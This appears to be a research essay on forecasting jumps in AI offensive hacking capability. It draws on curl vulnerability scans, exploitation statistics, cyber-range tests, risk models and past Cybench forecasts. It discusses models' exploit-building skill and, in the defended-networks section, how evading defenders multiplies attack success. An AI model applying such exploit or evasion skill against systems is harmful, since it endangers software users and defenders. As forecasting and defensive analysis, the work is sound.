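*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos Preview scan of curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Curl has more than 20 billion installations, and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the results, which curl's maintainers received on 6 May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with one of them, which they rated low in severity. Three others were false positives and the last was an ordinary bug.

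Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs to find. He also thought AI tools in general were much better than traditional ones at finding flaws. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier models had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could.

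Later discoveries make that reading less convincing. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities that people had found after Mythos Preview's scan in May. One had been in the code for 25 years, and the model missed it. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that in October the project prepared to fix 22 more, including its first high-severity flaw since 2023.

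Curl still had plenty of flaws in May, and one scan was a small sample of what a determined search could find. Stenberg never had direct access to the model. Someone else ran the scan and sent him a report, so nobody at curl could try different instructions or a longer search. The single finding is fair evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't overwhelmingly better than other tools at a fixed, modest level of effort, but poor evidence of what the model could do with more effort.

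In November, a newer Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. About 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, outside security firms judged 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed from its scans elsewhere to be valid. That figure is consistent with the curl results if "valid" includes bugs that a strict maintainer wouldn't call vulnerabilities.

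Counts of flaws also depend on how much time and patience maintainers have. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July because its members needed a rest, and in the autumn it raised the standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, by the November scan it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May.

Anthropic also lowered three of its own totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. By then it had found about 38,000 possible flaws, had reported 5,087 to maintainers and knew of 629 that they had patched. A forecaster could draw very different conclusions about discovery from these numbers, because the first mostly reflects how much Anthropic searched and the last reflects how quickly overworked maintainers can fix flaws.

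### From recorded flaws to attacks

The number of flaws publicly recorded each year more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a count of 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, had counted slightly more than 100,000 a day earlier. The company attributes most of the increase to searching with AI, but only 442 of the flaws, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Over the same period, the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

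Even if the share of recorded flaws that are exploited stays the same, the number exploited rises as the total grows. At 1.4%, it would be about 670 for 48,150 recorded flaws and 1,400 for 100,000. But the share hasn't been steady for long, as VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025. If that figure held for the whole of 2025, about 900 flaws were exploited, and a rise to 1,400 would be an increase of roughly 50%.

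Other counts also show exploitation rising more slowly than discovery. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that the US government's list of exploited flaws grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while recorded flaws rose 105%. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a 67% increase in the monthly rate. The sources use different definitions, so their agreement on the direction is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

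The share of recorded flaws that are exploited is a shaky measure because the number of exploited flaws and the number of recorded flaws change for different reasons. The tracking site Zero Day Clock chooses not to calculate it. More organisations can now issue the official identifiers for flaws, so the number of recorded flaws would have grown even without AI, and the share would have fallen. According to the site, this change did not affect the lists of exploited flaws. But Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, links a rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to security companies issuing many more identifiers for plugins for WordPress, a popular website system, which gives some reason to doubt the site's claim.

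Attackers also take time to exploit a flaw after it is published. The median delay was 80 days for flaws first seen exploited in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Many of the flaws recorded this autumn are therefore too new to know whether attackers will use them. However, Garrity found no early surge. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of the year, almost the same number as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. They had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws known to have been found with AI, or 1.3%, so AI-found flaws were not unusually dangerous.

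Attackers choose targets that are easy to reach and worth the effort. A third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's data were in content management systems, mostly WordPress plugins. Microsoft's October update listed 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. Benchmarks such as ExploitBench mainly test attacks on browser engines, where a working exploit is valuable but hard to build. A jump in that ability might change little for a criminal who can already get in through an old plugin.

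Benchmarks based on known flaws may still be closer to real attacks than they seem. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already have patches, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to compare programs before and after a patch and work out what was fixed. Building an exploit from a description of a flaw is a similar skill. But in May, Google also reported the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI, and thought it might have stopped a planned mass attack.

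### Defended networks

AISI's first two ranges simulate small networks without active defenders, and the model starts with access. Success there overstates what a model could do against an alert company. It may also give little warning of a future jump in real attacks. Suppose a model completes 45% of attacks when there are no defenders, but defenders catch it in 80% of attempts. If being caught always stops the attack and is unrelated to the model's other errors, 9% of attempts succeed.

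| Change in the model | Success on an undefended range | Success against defenders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 9% |
| Completes twice as many attacks | 90% | 18% |
| Also halves its chance of being caught | 90% | 54% |

The second improvement triples real success without changing the score on the range. So it matters that GPT-6 Astra barely improved at evasion while its other scores rose. If avoiding detection is the main obstacle, a sudden gain in evasion could help attackers more than several larger gains elsewhere. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would help measure this skill.

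### Turning scores into estimates of harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to connect test scores with damage. They first choose a scenario, defined by a type of attacker, a target and a method. They then estimate how much harm it causes without AI:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

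The researchers break the chance of success down further, into the steps of the attack. They then choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how each part of the formula would change if a model reached a given score. The experts give a best guess and a range. A computer draws values from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of possible damage. The result might be a 10% chance that losses exceed a certain amount in a year.

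In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, 9% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage, for a total of $36 million a year. Doubling the success rate would raise the total to $72 million. If AI also made attacks cheap enough for each group to attempt 20 a year, the total would reach $360 million. Hacking benchmarks measure only the chance of success, so they could leave out the factor that changes most.

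The weakest part of the method is the step from scores to probabilities, which depends on expert judgment. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check the results against. The indicators can also stop being informative. Murray and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to translate Cybench scores into risk, but Cybench is now saturated. A jump in capability makes the probabilities even harder to estimate because experts have to judge a level of ability that no attacker has yet had.

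Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are still useful because they can turn out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, its builders know they have to revise it, but a warning that risk has increased "significantly" can't be tested this way.

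## Whether the historical record carries over to AI offensive cyber capability

The most direct way to apply the historical record to AI and hacking is a short argument:

1. Large jumps were rare on metrics that people were trying to improve.
2. Offensive cyber capability is one of those metrics.
3. A year of past progress means the same thing for AI as for ships or explosives.
4. So large jumps in offensive cyber capability should be rare.

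The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three are open to dispute.

### The case for gradual progress and the case for jumps

AI Impacts considered a similar argument about AI in general early in its project, when it had verified only about five discontinuities. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines eleven reasons to expect a large jump around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). AI Impacts found these reasons "uncompelling, but not decisively so" and left the question open. It also described the base rate of such jumps across all technologies as extremely low, which now looks too strong because the finished study traced large, robust jumps to ten events.

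The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated the question at length in September 2021. Christiano expected mostly gradual progress because he thought the leading projects in a well-funded field had already made the large, easy improvements. A single trick might transform a project that lacked it, but would rarely transform the best one. In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano reduced his case to the beliefs that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work and that the larger the reward, the more people are already working on it.

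Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a small change in a technology can produce a huge change in results. One of his examples was a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, about 45 are left after 10,000 generations when the average is 0.999, but there are about 22 billion when it is 1.001. Yudkowsky agreed that important technologies often take a lot of work, but he thought some depend on an idea that nobody has found yet and have no useful predecessor.

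They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky said it contained little that was new but still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that this one still amounted to only a few years of progress.

Mythos Preview's results fit Christiano's view more easily. On Epoch AI's index, it was seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, so its nearest rival was only about four months behind. Christiano had said that pulling ahead in a field with heavy investment was hard, though it could still happen. He was also less certain than the label "gradualist" suggests, giving sudden progress about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. But his debate with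 Yudkowsky was about AI transforming the whole world, so it bears only indirectly on a single skill.

Thresholds could matter for hacking even if AI models improve smoothly. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that get slightly better every year until one can reach the next island. It argues that crossing a threshold may not cause a jump in value for money, because manufacturers would be willing to spend more to reach it. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets travelled at 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would then jump, but the first such gun would be far more expensive as well as far better.

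Something similar may have happened with Mythos Preview. A review by a former penetration tester, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, reports that the model took full control on 16 to 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 managed one or two. But GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run, so the gap per dollar was smaller, and the security company XBOW thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes. This is less reassuring if the attacker is a government that can easily afford the expensive model. The economic argument also assumes that people can see a threshold coming, because nobody pays extra to reach one they don't know about.

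Two other participants in the follow-up discussion disagreed about whether a base rate for all technologies is useful here. Rob Bensinger argued that it stops mattering once you know what kind of technology you are dealing with, just as someone in a bookshop needn't worry that most shops don't sell books. Rohin Shah preferred to start with the base rate, perhaps 5%, and change it only for a specific reason. The discovery of entirely new physics would have been such a reason for nuclear weapons, but he saw nothing comparable in AI.

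Shah's approach seems more suitable for forecasting hacking capability. A model that writes exploits is the same kind of system as one that writes ordinary software, so no obvious break makes the historical record irrelevant. But there are specific reasons to adjust the starting figure, the most important being how developers train their models.

### Was hacking a target or a by-product?

AI Impacts limited its claim that jumps are rare to metrics that somebody is trying to improve. Its example of an excluded metric is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might rise suddenly if one rich person took an interest. Christiano made a similar exception to explain why humans are so much better at technology than chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting for technological skill, and that features nobody is optimising can change very quickly. So even someone who expects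 gradual progress could accept a jump in AI hacking skill if that skill was a by-product of optimising for something else.

Carlini and colleagues attributed Mythos Preview's skill at exploits to general improvement, and said Anthropic had not explicitly trained it. Only a month earlier, they had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview's system card gives their account some support, because it reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and a general improvement should show up in more than one skill.

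Beren Millidge, who works on training AI models, suspected the opposite. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), he suggests that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive serious training in attacking and defending software. The method would be reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Hacking suits this method very well:

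- There is a vast supply of open-source software to practise on.
- Checking whether an attack worked is far easier than inventing one.
- Anthropic already had the software needed to train models on long coding tasks, and its safety tests could supply ready-made hacking exercises.

Millidge's main evidence was that Mythos Preview's scores had risen enormously in hacking, substantially in coding and less in most other areas. In his experience, a sharp gain in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill, as with competition mathematics and programming the year before. He stressed that he was speculating and had no inside information.

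The two accounts may be closer than they look. "Not explicitly trained" could mean that Anthropic used no hacking tasks at all, or that its ordinary coding exercises included some tasks that resemble hacking and it added no more than usual. For example, finding out why a program crashes is everyday software work, but it is also the first step in developing many exploits.

A later model, Claude Opus 5, provides something close to an experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, released in July, states that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic did not train the previous model in the series, Opus 4.8, on such tasks either. Any improvement between the two should therefore be mostly a by-product of other training.

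| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, number of full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147, trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Firefox 147, trials with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| CyScenarioBench, nine of its challenges | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose about fiftyfold without deliberate training. On the Firefox test, Opus 5's odds of a full exploit were 11 times those of Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5's were 7 times those of Opus 5. General improvement alone therefore produced a larger gain than the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest hacking model. This is good evidence that a large advance in exploit capability can be a by-product of general improvement, which makes Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview more believable.

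This evidence is not conclusive, partly because Anthropic is the only source on how it trained the models. Opus 5's training data extends to May 2026, so it may include descriptions of some of the software flaws used in these tests. Some of the data came from other AI models, so training on it could have transferred some hacking skill from a stronger model, though nothing published shows that this happened.

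On OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's own test with open-source software, Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 found one in 80%. But Opus 5 gained complete control of only four targets, against 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic also judged the two models comparable at AI research. If they are about equally able in general, Mythos 5's lead in exploits might come from the kind of training Millidge described. It might also come from another difference between them, such as size.

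Millidge's explanation and Anthropic's are both consistent with a jump in early 2026, but they lead to different expectations for later progress. If hacking had been neglected and Anthropic started training for it, the first gains would take unusually little effort, and later ones should be harder to find. Competitors could also copy the approach. Millidge thought the main obstacle was building good training exercises rather than model size, and expected open models to catch up within a year.

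If hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, it could jump again whenever general ability does, and past hacking scores might give little warning. Forecasters would then do better to track progress in coding as well. Opus 5's results are a reason to take the by-product explanation seriously.

Offensive cyber capability is only partly a metric that people were trying to improve. Attackers and security companies value it, but the companies that set the pace of AI progress have mainly aimed at coding and other general work, and at least one has deliberately held back hacking training from some of its models. In AI Impacts' terms, hacking looks more like a feature of a product than a measure of its overall value, and features jumped more often.

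### Releases and complete attacks

Developers release models at intervals, so users see steps even when progress in the laboratory is steady. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model released six months after its predecessor should have a horizon 2.4 times as long. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of each step depending on arbitrary decisions about release timing.

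AI Impacts' formula subtracts the six months, so it counts that model as exactly on trend. Separate releases can make progress look jerky, but a model gets ahead of trend only if a company puts an unusual amount of improvement into one release. A large increase in model size, one of Todd's explanations for Mythos Preview's general lead, could do this. Millidge also suspected such an increase and thought a new generation of chips had made it practical.

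Another possible cause is that an attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so a modest gain in the reliability of each step can greatly increase the number of complete attacks. This could explain only part of Mythos Preview's jump on the Firefox test, because partial control also rose sharply.

### Could smaller models already do it?

If much weaker models could already do what Mythos Preview did, then Mythos Preview was not a jump in capability. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, made part of this argument within days of the announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort) describes giving small, cheap models the relevant code from two flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

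All eight models recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw, which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, was much harder. Only one model explained it fully, and another explained it partly. The ranking of the models also changed from task to task. For example, one model assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but labelled the OpenBSD code safe.

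Fort concluded that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model itself. He acknowledged that the tests did not show small models finding and exploiting a flaw on their own. AISLE had selected the code in advance, and finding the relevant code is a large part of the work in a program with thousands of files. For the OpenBSD flaw, AISLE also told the models which behaviour to consider. It asked the models how an exploit might work but didn't have them build one.

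A more serious weakness is that the models often failed to recognize when the flaw had been fixed. After a reader pointed out that one small model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, AISLE ran six models three times each on the faulty and repaired versions. All 18 runs on the faulty code were correct, but only six of the 18 on the repaired code were. Only one model was right every time.

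False alarms on that scale would make a wide search useless. Suppose one function in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed function but also two-thirds of the safe ones. Scanning a thousand functions would produce one real discovery and about 666 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on freshly repaired functions, which look a lot like faulty ones. Even so, a high detection rate is impressive only if the model can also recognise safe code.

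*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that the security company Semgrep ran a test without AISLE's hints. Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files and told them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. This suggests that Mythos Preview had done something earlier models could not.

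Even so, the comparison is uneven. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs that cost nearly $20,000 in total, although the successful run cost under $50. A few failures by an older model don't show that a thousand attempts would also have failed. Carlini and colleagues directed different runs to different files, so it is unclear how often Mythos Preview would have succeeded under Semgrep's conditions.

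Fort defended AISLE's approach in the comments on that review, pointing out that AISLE's full system had found six vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos Preview's scan had found one. This is decent evidence that good software around a model can make up for a weaker model. It is much weaker evidence of what small models can do alone, and AISLE has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Together, the tests suggest that the ability to recognise flaws had been spreading gradually before Mythos Preview. The ability to filter out false positives may have improved more suddenly. Epoch AI likewise thought that Mythos Preview was better at discovery mostly because it produced fewer false positives and was better at judging which flaws were serious. AISLE's tests did not include building a working exploit, so their results give little reason to doubt the jump in exploit development.

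### What a year of progress means

The premise that a year of progress means the same thing for AI as for older technologies is the weakest of the three. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the ten years needed for a moderate discontinuity contain about 25.5 doublings, which is an improvement of roughly 48 million times. By comparison, a lead of seven months is about 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8. (This is a rough conversion, since the seven months comes from Epoch AI's index and the doubling time from AISI's tasks.)

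The table shows how much progress an immediate 2.8-fold improvement would represent for technologies that advance at different speeds.

| Metric | Usual doubling time | A 2.8-fold jump is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial light before 1943 | about 140 years | about 210 years |
| Book production before the printing press | 104 years | about 155 years |
| A metric growing 2% a year | 35 years | 52 years |
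| A metric doubling every two years | 2 years | 3 years |
| AI time horizon on hacking tasks | 4.7 months | 7 months |

A 2.8-fold improvement would have been a large discontinuity in medieval book production, but it is far below the threshold for AI. It amounts to ten years of progress at the usual rate only if the metric normally takes at least 6.7 years to double. Ten-year jumps are therefore rare in fast-moving fields partly because they require larger proportional improvements, so their rarity can't show that these fields advance smoothly.

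Time is still a sensible measure, because a model that arrives seven months early takes seven months of preparation away from defenders, however fast the field is moving. But the ten-year threshold is a poor fit here, since it suits technologies that take decades to change. AI Impacts didn't always apply it. Its early page on AGI calls a 2007 advance in computer chess a discontinuity, although the advance was worth only a little over five years of progress.

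One alternative is to measure a lead in typical gaps between releases. Among the models with the strongest published hacking results in 2026, Opus 4.6 came out in February, Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The average gap was a little over two months, so Mythos Preview's seven-month lead equals about three releases. LED lighting improved in steps about 3.6 years apart, so a lead of three steps would be about ten years. By this measure, Mythos Preview's lead was about as large as a moderate discontinuity in LEDs.

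The comparison uses only one older technology, and companies can change its unit, the release, by changing how often they release models. If they released a slightly better model every two weeks, a seven-month lead would equal 15 releases without being any more dangerous.

A forecaster could also compare a lead with the usual scatter of results around the trend line. A seven-month lead is exceptional if leading models normally fall within a month or two of the line, but unremarkable if they are often five months early or late. This allows comparisons between fast and slow technologies because it measures how unusual a result is for its own field. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months describes the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's own lead, so a forecaster would still need to know how far earlier models fell from the line.

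Measuring a jump against the trend's scatter also leaves out its practical consequences. On a very regular trend, a model could be far outside the normal range and still arrive only three weeks early, and few organisations would have done much differently with three more weeks.

For defenders, it is most useful to compare the seven-month lead with the time they need to respond. Carlini and colleagues promise to publish details of the flaws they report no later than 135 days after telling the software's maker. The lead is about 1.6 times as long. If Mythos Preview had arrived on trend, a maker could have used the extra seven months to receive a report, repair the flaw and see the details published, with more than two months left for customers to install the repair. An organisation that takes 14 months to replace old equipment would have had half the time it needs.

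This doesn't set a single threshold, because a lead that barely affects one organisation may leave another exposed for months. It also means forecasters can't simply convert the historical frequencies into the new unit. To find out how often past jumps happened faster than people could adapt, someone would have to go back through AI Impacts' cases and estimate how long the people affected by each one needed.

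## Turning the record into a forecast, and how past forecasts did

A forecast of a jump is useful only if people can later agree on whether the jump happened. Official warnings about AI and hacking are often too vague for that. The title of NCSC's *Cyber chief*, for example, warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The period is clear, but it is unclear whether an attack would count if the intruder had only used a chatbot to polish one email. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months, as Martin reported. By late September, people could still disagree about whether this had happened, because there had been a record number of patches but no matching rise in attacks.

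A forecast that people can check has to state five things. Here is one way to fill them in:

- **Task:** short, self-contained hacking tasks like those in AISI's collection
- **Metric:** the 80% time horizon, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task
- **Baseline:** an exponential curve through the leading models' results from late 2024 to the day of the forecast
- **Size of jump:** at least seven months ahead of that curve
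- **Period:** models released during 2027

The test must also be able to measure the jump, so AISI would need tasks longer than its current 12-hour maximum before anyone could resolve this forecast.

### Counting jumps across many tests

The simplest way to put a probability on a jump is to borrow one from history. In AI Impacts' study, large, robust discontinuities made up an average of 1.4% of each trend's new data points. If every new result on a hacking test had the same chance of being a jump, and the results were independent, then for n results:

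chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − 0.014)ⁿ

The chance is 1.4% for one result, 13% for ten and 57% for sixty. Sixty results in a year is realistic, because Epoch AI's hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks and four leading models might each be tested on all of them.

A forecaster who chose a single benchmark in January would see only four of those results and have a 5.5% chance of seeing a jump, compared with 57% for a forecaster who waited until December and wrote about whichever benchmark had moved most. A dramatic result on one test is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual has happened, unless the forecaster named the test beforehand.

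The 57% is only an illustration, partly because results from the same model are correlated. If a model that jumps on one benchmark jumps on all fifteen, the year contains four independent results and the chance falls to 5.5%. If the benchmarks measure three unrelated skills, there are twelve and the chance is 16%. The truth is probably in between, since GPT-6 Astra improved on most of the tests Irregular ran but hardly at all on evasion.

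The 100-year threshold behind the 1.4% is a bigger problem. For hacking time horizons, a 100-year jump would mean about 255 doublings, which no test could measure. The 1.4% is also probably too high, given how AI Impacts chose its cases. A forecaster needs a different figure for the chance of a jump in each result, but the effect of watching many tests applies whatever that figure is.

### Using the field's own scatter

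Another approach is to measure how irregular progress in the field has been and estimate how large a surprise that irregularity would normally produce. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the cost of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and beer. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper.

They modelled progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so an unusually good year permanently lowers the cost from which later years start. A forecaster using a fixed trend line would instead expect costs to return to the line after a good year.

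The forecast itself is simple: take the latest value and add the average past change for each step ahead. If m is the number of past changes, τ is the number of steps ahead and K is the typical size of a shock, estimated from those m changes, then:

expected squared error ÷ K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ accounts for the new shock that each further step brings. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, since a small error in the yearly rate adds up over time. The fraction at the front allows for the uncertainty in K, and it falls from 2 with five past changes to 1.07 with thirty.

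Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from various past dates, using only the latest six years of data available at each date. Across 6,391 forecasts, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implied, apparently because good years tended to follow good years. They adjusted the model to allow for this.

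To apply the simpler version to hacking, let each step be a quarter of a year. AISI's trend from late 2024 to February 2026 then contains about five past changes. Nobody seems to have published the typical size of a shock, so suppose that it is half a doubling of the time horizon per quarter. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the 95% ranges would be:

| Past quarterly changes | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
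|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 months early or late | 17.5 months early or late |
| 30 | 5 months early or late | 10 months early or late |

With only five past changes to estimate normal variation from, a model seven months ahead of a forecast made one quarter earlier would be at the edge of that variation. The same lead over a forecast made a year earlier would be unremarkable.

The shocks may well be larger than half a doubling. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Their fitted line implies shocks of about one doubling per quarter for something that doubles every 4.7 months. This is only a rough guide, because it extends the line far beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest technology they studied, and applies a finding about costs to a skill. The next table shows how much the size of the shocks affects the chance that, in a year of quarterly forecasts,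 at least one result arrives a given amount earlier than forecast.

| Result arrives early by at least | If shocks are half a doubling | If shocks are one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 34% | 67% |
| 7 months | 10% | 41% |
| 12 months | 2% | 15% |

These figures treat the four quarters as independent, which makes them somewhat too high, and they leave out the tendency of good periods to cluster. Even so, the chance of a seven-month surprise ranges from 10% to 41% depending on a quantity that someone could estimate from AISI's existing results. Estimating it would probably improve the forecast more than finding another dozen historical jumps.

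More data would help too. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, errors fell as they used more of each technology's history, up to 16 past changes, the most they tried in their main comparison. People forecasting hacking ability can't simply do the same, because data going back to 2019 includes models that could barely attempt the tasks. Ho and colleagues faced a similar problem with AI in general. Assuming the existing trend continues, they projected a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

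### Why the usual error curve may miss jumps

The percentages in the table come from Student's t distribution, which is the right choice when K is estimated from a few observations. It gives large surprises a higher probability than a normal curve does. With shocks of half a doubling, the chance of a seven-month surprise in a single quarter is 2.7% under Student's t and 0.3% under a normal curve.

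Both may be too low if jumps have different causes from ordinary progress. Suppose that quarterly shocks to hacking ability are usually about half a doubling, but each quarter also has a 5% chance of an extra three doublings, perhaps from a new training method. A record of five quarters would contain no such jump 77% of the time, so most forecasters would estimate K from quiet periods alone. A normal curve would give a three-doubling surprise a chance of about 1 in 50 million. Student's t would give about 0.3%, still far below the true figure of roughly 5%.

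Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that large errors were more common than their model implied. Trends sometimes broke, but not badly or often enough to make forecasting useless. However, their data were mostly unit costs of products already on sale, and hacking tests are arguably more like the product features that jumped most often in AI Impacts' study. A cautious forecaster would therefore add a separate allowance for jumps, though its size would be largely a matter of judgment.

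### Forecasts of Cybench scores

The Cybench puzzles are the subject of two numerical forecasts with known outcomes. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most were fairly junior and expected AI to advance quickly. The best Cybench score at the time was 35%, and the median respondent expected 62% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

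Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a statistical method instead. They projected future models' ratings in Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models, and converted those ratings into benchmark scores using an S-shaped curve. They forecast that in January 2026 models would score 66% on Cybench with the best available supporting software and 55% with simple software.

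Both groups also made forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

| | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median | 62% | 88% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best software | 66% | 87% |
| Outcome at the end of 2025 | 82% | 80.9% |

The crowd and the statistical model made nearly the same mistakes, underestimating hacking and overestimating software repair, so their agreement in early 2025 was only weak evidence that they were right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that, for older technologies, forecasts based on time and forecasts based on cumulative production also usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

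The survey's error was larger than it looks in percentage points. In log-odds, the median respondent expected a rise of 1.1, but the score rose by 2.1, almost twice as much. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely reasons. Some respondents thought the puzzles were hard but did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because a model that was good at hacking would attract scrutiny, so they misjudged what companies would publish rather than what models could do.

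Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Nearly all their data came from models that predated the spread of reasoning models. They also noticed that better supporting software raised Cybench scores much less than SWE-bench scores, probably because few people had tried to get the best out of models on Cybench. Later efforts to do so could have raised scores even if the models' underlying ability had followed the forecast.

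Their estimate of when a model would reach 90% on Cybench was further off. The best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 100% in Anthropic's test, two months before the interval began. Anthropic used only a subset of the puzzles, which makes the comparison slightly unfair but probably doesn't explain such a large error. The interval also extended much further after the best guess than before it.

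The method's year-ahead forecast for Cybench was off by 16 percentage points, a larger error than earlier checks had suggested. When Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on past results for leading models, its typical error was 9.5 points. Some of those checks involved forecasts only two months ahead, and they used tests of knowledge and reasoning instead of hacking.

Respondents judged their own uncertainty somewhat better. Of the 130 who gave a valid 80% interval for the Cybench score, 70% gave one that contained the true score, so as a group they were moderately overconfident. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' hacking risk from "low" to "medium" during 2025, which it did.

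Forecasters should not expect faster progress in every area. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff, who all finished in the top 41 of 413, did especially well on Cybench, but their worst results came from overpredicting progress on software repair or machine-learning research.

Expert panels have a longer record of forecasting AI in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) gave probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks. Specialists did better, at 21% to 44%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. The forecasters tended to underestimate AI, but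 these questions covered mathematics and language, so they don't show how large the error would be for hacking.

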